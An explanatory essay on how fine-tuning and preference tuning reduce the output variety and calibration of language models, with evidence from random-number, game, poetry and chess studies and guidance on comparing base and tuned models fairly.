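In 2022, users of text-davinci-002 noticed that it often gave nearly the same answer when an open question was repeated, even at temperature 1. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, called this "mode collapse", a term from research on image generators. When asked whether bugs are real, the model usually replied that there is no one answer, whereas the original davinci's answers varied widely. Many of the tokens in text-davinci-002's reply had a probability above 99%.

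The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt was just "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There" 36% of the time. Starting with "There" usually led to the noncommittal answer.

Janus first blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's loss of variety, then corrected this because OpenAI had used FeedME, which trains a model to imitate highly rated answers. That was apparently enough to cause the problem. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 didn't. Janus had compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, which spread its choices fairly evenly. But text-davinci-002's actual base model was code-davinci-002, which gave less varied numbers than text-davinci-003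 on one prompt.

One reader objected that measuring variety one token at a time can miss the problem. In this reader's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 could easily switch topics and forms. Janus's post includes an extreme example from Paul Christiano, who said OpenAI had once accidentally over-optimized a GPT model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model could vary its wording a lot and still tell only one story. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the variety of tokens and of whole outputs separately, and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

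ChatGPT's jokes are a well-known example of repetition across whole outputs. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) had it generate 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% of them were the same 25 jokes.

### Why raising the temperature doesn't help much

If tuning only made a model more confident, a higher temperature should undo the effect. When Janus tried this with text-davinci-002, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

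Suppose a model gives its usual next token a probability of 99%. Ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual choice | 99% | 91% | 39% |
| One of ten sensible alternatives | 0.99% | 7% | 10% |
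| One of 50,000 unsuitable tokens | 0.01% | 3% | 51% |

Each unsuitable token is still very unlikely at a temperature of 1.9, but there are so many that one of them comes up half the time.

Forcing the model to use a different word often didn't change how its answer ended either. Janus changed words partway through the answer about bugs and let the model continue. It usually adapted for a sentence or so, then went back to saying that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real.

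### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a better-controlled comparison between the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four tuned versions of each. Three versions came from Tulu 3, an open tuning recipe: one with SFT only, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct, which used SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, a method that keeps the best of several sampled answers.

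Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but by a standard measure the tuned models' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The SFT-only version was the least skewed of the four tuned models.

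The number 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. People asked for a random number also favour 7, and the base models probably learned the bias from human writing. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that an answer which stands out slightly in one family's base model can predict what a tuned model from another family will settle on. This suggests that the favourite depends more on the task and the training text than on any one company's tuning.

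West and Potts also raised the tuned models' temperature until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less even than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers, as in the table above.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found the same result in other models. It compared 15 matched pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model's number choices were less even in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 10, the tuned models' most common answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests.

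When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base models did. At 70 billion parameters, this was true of three of the four tuned models. The tuned models did this by avoiding repeats, and most often produced a sequence with none. A random sequence of ten integers from 0 to 10 most often has three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, and has none only about once in 650 tries.

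### Games that reward unpredictability

In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who spots the pattern. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the probability of each of the model's moves and always countered the most likely one. If a model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the program plays paper. The model then loses 50% of the time, ties 25% and wins 25%, for a net score of −25.

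The models also played hide-and-seek, in which each model picks one of seven hiding places and the program searches the one the model is most likely to pick. The table gives each model's net score, which is its wins minus its losses, in percentage points. A player who hides at random wins six times out of seven, for a net score of about 71.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
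|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though never as well as random play. In rock-paper-scissors, its most likely move usually had a probability of around 50%. The larger Llama-Instruct sometimes became almost completely predictable. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or tie than after a loss, as people often are.

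Few human opponents can see a model's probabilities, so the scores exaggerate the practical disadvantage. A model that can run code could also use a random number generator. But anyone would notice a very strong habit. *SimpleStrat*, which proposes a method for getting more varied answers, gives the example of a model that plays rock 99 times out of 100.

### The poetry contest

West and Potts also tested whether this predictability affects creative writing. They had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they randomly chose five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu version. Crowd workers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, in separate tasks. West and Potts used the 720 comparisons, 60 for each combination of topic and criterion, to rank the 15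 poems on each topic.

| Model | Topics won on originality | Topics won on pleasantness | Topics won on preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and brain receptors. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems begin with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly".

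Four topics are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but if the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four only about once in 81 tries. The contest also favors a model whose quality varies a lot, because it rewards the single best poem. In the preference ranking, the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, even though one of them won.

Preference rankings correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the people who supply preference-tuning data share these tastes, tuning will reward pleasantness in poems but not originality. Training on their judgements could therefore make a model less useful to a poet even though its answers look better.

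### Which stage of tuning reduces variety

Both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, such as RLHF, seem to reduce variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. To measure variety, they had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike.

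RLHF produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4, including on kinds of input that were not in the training data. Its advantage was largest on requests with several steps, the hardest of these tests. Kirk and colleagues conclude that current methods trade variety for generalization, and suggest that SFT may suit tasks such as story writing better.

The KL penalty should help preserve variety, but when the researchers strengthened it, both performance and variety fell, and they don't know why. They also used the reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT outputs. The chosen summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the SFT model's on two of the three measures, so the reward model alone can't explain RLHF's loss of variety on those two.

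These results are for one narrow task, where some loss of variety may be welcome, since two good summaries of the same post should be similar. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the models, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers. They also didn't test the base model, so we can't tell from this study how much variety SFT had already removed.

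In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and its Tulu versions continue poems, and scored how much the outputs differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT caused about 70% of the total loss of variety, which fits what happened with text-davinci-002.

The tuning data, as well as the method, affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Two versions went through SFT, DPO and RL in the same order but with different data, and they lost different amounts of variety. One of them writes out its reasoning before answering, but its loss of variety was in the model's parameters, not a side effect of that format.

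Several studies have tried to measure how much variety tuning removes overall. *Towards Physical Intuitions* cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman (2025) that a base model has about 12 plausible next steps at each point, and a tuned model about 1.2. Over ten steps, that would give the base model about 62 billion possible continuations and the tuned model about six.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, and grouped answers that shared enough two-word phrases. The base model's answers formed 9.3 groups per question on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.6. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model. Because answers were grouped by wording, some of the base model's answers in different groups may have meant the same thing.

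### A taste for the familiar

Tuning with a KL-penalized reward should leave the odds between two equally good answers unchanged, so it isn't obvious why it would reduce variety among good answers. Zhang and colleagues propose that people prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency they call typicality bias. In 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, they found that the raters tended to rate a response as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

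They express this by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the formula for the optimum, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. The bias raises γ from 1 to a higher value, which shifts probability from less likely answers to equally good ones that were already more likely. Karan and Du deliberately apply the same sharpening in power sampling.

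For example, suppose that before tuning, a model outputs one of two equally funny jokes, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.57 with one base model. With that α and a β of 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and the tuned model would output the first joke 94% of the time.

This estimate may not apply to every kind of text, since people in OpenAI's summarization study didn't tend to prefer the more likely summaries. But that study didn't limit the comparison to equally accurate summaries, so other differences could have hidden a preference for familiar wording.

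The bias might also help explain mode collapse in text-davinci-002, which never had a reward model of its own. If raters gave top marks more often to familiar-sounding answers, FeedME would have trained the model on less varied answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five responses together with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a tuned model asked for one joke will most likely give the same joke each time, but will most likely give a varied set when asked for several.

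When asked directly three times for a story starting "Without a goodbye", the model began each one with a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ collapsing mid-song.

People rated the similarity of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

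| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On the poem task, the final Tulu models kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with about a quarter with direct requests. The simplest version of the verbalized sampling prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

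The variety was useful when Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write mathematics problems for training smaller models. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three benchmarks before this training. Training on 1,000 problems from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

The evidence that asking for probabilities helps is weaker. For jokes, asking for a list without them did nearly as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left out of its main experiments verbalized sampling, which did no better overall than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of them within 100 answers when asked for a list, 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. In a list, each answer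 can depend on the ones before it, which is also how West and Potts's tuned models spread their numbers more evenly.

Another approach, *Intent Factored Generation*, first samples a few keywords or a summary, then writes the answer from them. It can use a high temperature for the first step, where variety is most useful, without garbling the final text.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by probability, then calculate

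ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the average probability in the group.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a probability of 60% and gets 30 of them right, and it gives the other 50 a probability of 90% and gets 45 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. After tuning, it chooses the same answers but raises their probabilities to 80% and 98%. The gaps between probability and accuracy are now 20 and 8 percentage points, which average to an ECE of 0.14. Its accuracy is still 75%, but someone who trusted the 98% probability would expect one mistake in those 50 answers and get five.

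GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after tuning. On a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after RLHF. This is expected, because preference tuning, unlike next-token training, doesn't reward matching the real frequencies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, also notes that RLHF skews a model's probabilities towards the likelier answers.

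Tuning doesn't necessarily remove a model's information about uncertainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that an Anthropic model with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed this. That works on multiple-choice questions because only a few answers are possible, so the extra probability isn't spread over 50,000 unsuitable tokens.

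Tuned models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, these statements were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often cutting the ECE by about half. As with verbalized sampling, asking the model to write out its uncertainty recovered information that ordinary sampling did not show.

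Loss of variety is also a problem for programs that estimate uncertainty by asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The tuned Qwen model's ten answers all fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, and such a program would report no uncertainty on those questions, whether or not the answers were right.

### Changes in writing style

Tuning can make a model less able to continue text in someone else's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave 16 models the first 500 words of human-written texts in many genres and compared their continuations with the real ones. Base models such as davinci-002 continued the text, but tuned models tended to summarize it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to instruct them to continue in the same style.

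The researchers scored each text on six dimensions, such as how narrative it is, using grammatical features that tend to occur together. Human writers' style also changes within a text, so the researchers measured each model's shift relative to the normal difference between the two parts of a human text. Most models shifted in similar directions. Their continuations were less personal and more informational than the originals, and depended less on the reader knowing the time and place. Scores for narrative style changed little.

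Most of the models in the study were tuned, but a shared shift could also come from pretraining. *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (Reinhart et al., 2025) provides better evidence about tuning. It compared the grammar and rhetoric of human and machine-written texts, and found that instruction-tuned models differed more from human writing than base models did.

Developers can also make the same habit more common in one model and less common in another. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of machine-written text. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, compared with an average of 3.2 in a small sample of published essays. Freeburg had no base version of GPT-4.1 to test, so it is unclear how much of its em dash use came from tuning.

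### The chess case

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for its older completions interface, where it continues a prompt instead of replying to chat messages. Users soon found that it could play chess. They gave it the moves so far in PGN, the standard text notation for chess games (such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), and took the next move from its continuation.

In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play hundreds of games against chess engines and estimated its Elo rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player. It attempted an illegal move in 16% of games, or about one move in 230 if it makes 40 moves per game. The chat models gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were much less reliable, and Acher took this as evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess.

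But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to play chess. It also isn't known to share a base model with gpt-3.5-turbo. The difference in their chess play could come from dialogue tuning, the chat format, or the two models' training data.

Being a base model is not enough to make a model good at chess. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), the blogger Dynomight had a range of models play the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, while OpenAI's chat models and the open-weight models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, played terribly.

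OpenAI's training data may explain its advantage over the open models at chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5's data was similar, it would have learned to continue games mostly from strong players. But that can't explain why GPT-4's chat version played so unreliably.

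Dynomight's follow-up, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess anomaly now* (2024), suggests that the chat format contributes to weak play. GPT-4o, a chat model, played much better when the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to repeat the whole game before giving the next move. Repeating the game probably helps because the new move continues a game record in the model's own output, much as it would in the training text. In a normal chat, the record is in the user's message, and the model has to start its reply with a single move.

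GPT-4o didn't play as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, even with this prompt. Chat tuning may have weakened its chess, or a better prompt may exist. Testing GPT-4o's base model on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI never offered it to the public.

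## How to compare a base model with a tuned one fairly

A comparison of base and tuned models can be a "user test" of which model serves a user better given an ordinary request and default settings, or an "ability test" of which model can do more when someone uses each of them well. The two tests need different rules.

On restaurant reviews, davinci got 10% of its answers right without examples in the prompt and 99% with three. The first score is more useful to a company that wants to add a model to its website and has no time to write prompts, while a researcher who wants to know what tuning taught the model needs the second.

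| Choice | User test | Ability test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the user's own words | the best prompt found for each model, with equal effort |
| Decoding settings | the defaults | the best settings for each model |
| Unusable answers | failures | reported separately |
| Attempts | one | one, and many |
| Follow-up questions | each model continues its own conversation | both models continue the same conversation |

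### Matched pairs and equal effort

Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing a tuned model with the base model it was made from. The developer has to confirm which base model it tuned, because model names aren't enough to establish a match. For example, it is uncertain whether davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo are such a pair.

The same prompt can favor one model, since a bare instruction suits the tuned model and an unfinished document suits the base model. A test of ability should therefore put equal effort into prompting each model. For each one, the tester could try 20 prompts, written in the same number of hours by people who know that kind of model. The tuned model should also get its chat template, because it may behave much like a base model without one.

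Ye and colleagues gathered many prompts and kept the three that performed best on each dataset, but they didn't use all three for davinci as they did for the other models. If the chosen prompts suited tuned models better, the base models were at a disadvantage.

The tester should choose prompts on practice questions and save the test questions for the final comparison. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the tester tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The highest score will average about 91% by luck alone. Using the same 100 questions for every prompt reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it. The overestimate is also larger for the model with more candidate prompts.

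### Decoding settings and answer formats

Using the same decoding settings for both models puts the base model at a disadvantage, as using the same prompts does, because ordinary sampling hurts base models more. The tester can usually run a small search for good settings for each model on the practice questions. For example, four temperatures, two values of top-p and two repetition penalties make 16 combinations to try.

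*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference tuning, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for every model. At that top-p, the program always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 10%. These settings are reasonable for comparing tuned models with each other, but a base model might get stuck repeating itself.

Marking can favour either model. A strict program may reject a correct answer because the chat model put it in a full sentence, or because the base model went on to invent a new question. The tester can cut off the base model's text where the new question starts and use a program to extract the answer from the rest. Someone then needs to check a sample of each model's answers by hand, because the program may make more mistakes with one model than with the other. Suppose a tuned model is right 80% of the time and its base model 75%. If the program misses 10% of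 the tuned model's correct answers but only 1% of the base model's, the base model will score higher, at about 74% to the tuned model's 72%.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but scores on them can depend on the order of the answer options. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) shuffled the options in MMLU, and also tried always putting the correct answer under the same letter. These changes altered which models ranked highest. Averaging each model's score over several orders of the options makes the comparison fairer.

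### Several attempts and follow-up questions

One attempt per question is right for a user test. An ability test should also report pass@k, because a base model may reach a correct answer less reliably than a tuned one. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

Pass@k is estimated as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 20 attempts, pass@10 is about 76%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with p set to the observed success rate of 10%, gives 65%. On average, this formula underestimates pass@k when the total number of attempts is small.

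Pass@k is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time. Even on open questions, someone should read a sample of the solutions to check that correct answers didn't come from bad reasoning. The answer-length limit should also be high enough for both models to finish, since that limit decided some of the disputes over pass@k.

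When a test includes follow-up questions, the tester has to choose which first answer precedes them. If the test measures what users would experience, each model should continue from its own first answer, because a bad one affects the rest of a user's conversation. If it measures the ability to answer follow-ups, both models should continue from the same first answer, so that differences between their first answers don't affect the second score. The base model's prompt should include example conversations with follow-ups. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding such examples closed about half of the second-turn gap for two models.

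### Why perplexity works better for base models

Researchers can compute perplexity without a prompt, sampling or a judge, but it measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They average the pretraining loss over the tokens of a text the model hasn't seen. This average is called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

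In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers' progress and published OpenAI's own results. The results cover the base models of 13 systems from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for recent models. The models were clearly better after each drop.

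But the numbers describe only the base models. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of four OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, alongside their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability index of the finished model |
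|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a better base than GPT-4o and a higher index. But o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking the four finished models by the loss of their bases would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 has the highest index.

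A larger set of open-weight models shows the same thing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity together predicted its capability score well. Among models whose bases had equal perplexity, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so something other than better next-token prediction was improving them.

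Measuring the tuned model's own perplexity doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that at every position in a text there are two possible tokens, and that a base model gives its first choice a probability of 75% and is right 75% of the time. Its log-perplexity is 0.56. Tuning raises the probability of the first choice to 99% everywhere without changing which token it is. The log-perplexity roughly doubles, to 1.16, although the two models would write the same text at temperature 0. Ivanov's more extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

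Sharma and colleagues found this problem in real models. To measure how much models know about a field, they took sentences from scientific papers and cut them off just before a technical term. One prompt ends with "involved the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay", because experience replay is a reinforcement learning technique. They recorded how highly each model ranked the correct token, because the rank doesn't change when tuning makes a model uniformly more confident. In the example with two tokens, the ranks would be the same before and after tuning.

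Perplexity agreed well with the ranks of six base models on a reference test written by Claude Sonnet 4, but it was not a reliable guide to the ranks of the six tuned versions. It was also unreliable when the researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on a series of 12 scientific fields, so perplexity can mislead even without chat tuning.

The base models usually did slightly better than their tuned versions on Sharma and colleagues' rank measure. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 did worse after tuning in all four fields tested, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B lost less and sometimes improved. But the test involves finishing sentences from papers, which is what base models are trained to do, and they acknowledge that this could affect the results for chat models. The test is unfair to tuned models, much as a bare instruction is unfair to base models, because a tuned model that ranks "Replay"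 lower may still explain the technique well when asked.

Perplexity per token can mislead even when comparing two base models, because models split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, both have a total loss of 200. They predict the passage equally well, but the first has the lower perplexity per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

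The choice of text also matters, because a good result on one kind may not carry over to another. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) therefore built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. OpenAI's figures don't include davinci. Even if they did, they would probably exaggerate the difference between davinci and its code-trained successors, because they are for code.

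### Practice on the test task

A tuned model may do well on a benchmark because its tuning data contained many similar questions. This is different from having seen the test questions, and it isn't cheating, but it makes a comparison hard to interpret because the score reflects practice as well as general ability. Ye and colleagues noticed that text-davinci-001 was poor at finding names and labelling parts of speech, yet about as good as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 at reading comprehension. They suspect text-davinci-001's fine-tuning data included reading comprehension.

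*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing it. The paper applied this method to models from many families. Before the fine-tuning, newer models beat older ones that had used similar amounts of training compute. Afterwards, most of that advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came mainly from more training on similar tasks. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly above a certain model size also appeared more gradually.

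One way to compare a base model with its tuned version is to train both on the same few thousand problems before testing them. If a 20-point gap shrinks to 2, tuning had mostly given the model practice with that kind of problem. If the gap only shrinks to 15, the tuned model probably learned something more general, or something that takes more data to teach. This method only works for testing ability. It doesn't show what a user would have got from the base model, because the extra training has changed it.

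An easier precaution is to write new questions on unusual tasks. Sharma and colleagues' method can generate a new test from any collection of recent papers, which protects against models having seen the questions. A model could still have practiced this kind of task, though, by training on sentence completion in general.

### Judges who prefer long answers

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so people or AI models have to judge the answers, and both tend to prefer longer ones. Preference tuning often makes answers longer, so if a tuned model wins 73% of comparisons against its base model, it may have won some of them because its answers were longer.

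Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this statistically. As *RainbowPO* describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the AI judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

P(win) = σ(m + i + ℓ·d)

where m is the effect of the model, i the effect of the instruction, d the difference in length and ℓ the judge's taste for length. The function σ is the one in InstructGPT's reward model. After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to 0 and calculate what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. Suppose m and i add up to 0.4 and the extra length contributes 0.6. The raw win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the length-controlled one is σ(0.4), or 60%.

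This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and those of Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The higher correlation is good evidence that the corrected scores match human votes more closely, but the voters may also favor long, tidily formatted answers.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators therefore introduced style control, which applies the same kind of regression to people's votes. The regression accounts for the length of the answers and how many headings, lists and bold phrases they contain. Length had the largest effect. After this correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

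The correction can fail when a model's answers are all about the same length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires some short and some long answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a tuned model always writes 400 words and its base model always writes 50, no regression can separate the effect of the model from the effect of length. The paper suggests asking each model for shorter or longer answers so that the lengths vary.

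Length control can also overcorrect, because a longer answer is sometimes better for what it adds, such as a step that the short answer left out. Reporting the win rate with and without the correction gives the reader a range.

Correcting for length doesn't help when a judge misses errors, as crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' study, or favours a chatty style over correct answers, as GPT-4o did in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment. Testers should therefore mark correctness separately wherever they have an answer key or an expert, and use judges only for the rest. Judges should not know which model wrote which answer, and testers should vary the order of the answers, as AlpacaEval does by default.

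### How many questions are enough

If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n randomly chosen questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is 85% accurate, a test of 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of 7.0 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 has a margin of 2.2. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 4,900 questions.

Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on 100 questions per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the later models on every question. The 100-question samples limit the precision of their comparisons between base and tuned models. On MNLI with three examples, the base model code-davinci-002 scored 75% and the tuned model text-davinci-002 scored 70%. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the true order could easily be the reverse. On SemEval Laptop,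 they scored 97.0% and 85.4%, with a margin of about 5 points, so the base model's lead there is almost certainly real.

The paper reports code-davinci-002's laptop score as 97.00 ± 1.00, which makes the score look more precise than it is. The 1.00 is the spread across three prompts. It leaves out the sampling error from using only 100 questions, which adds more than 3 points either way.

A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Suppose a tuned model gets 85 of 100 questions right and its base model gets 80. If they answered different questions, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be 10.5 points. If they answered the same questions, with 10 that only the tuned model got right and 5 that only the base model got right, the margin would be 7.5 points. With 1,000 shared questions in the same proportions,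 it would fall to 2.4 points, which is small enough to establish the tuned model's lead.

Comparing models on many datasets will also produce some differences by chance. If two models are equally good, tests on 21 datasets at the 95% confidence level should still show about one apparent difference.

### Splitting the gap between davinci and ChatGPT

With these rules, a tester could measure how much of the gap between davinci and the original ChatGPT comes from each of four factors: a newer base model, better prompting, SFT and preference tuning. The tester would need davinci, ChatGPT's own base model, that base model after SFT, and the finished ChatGPT.

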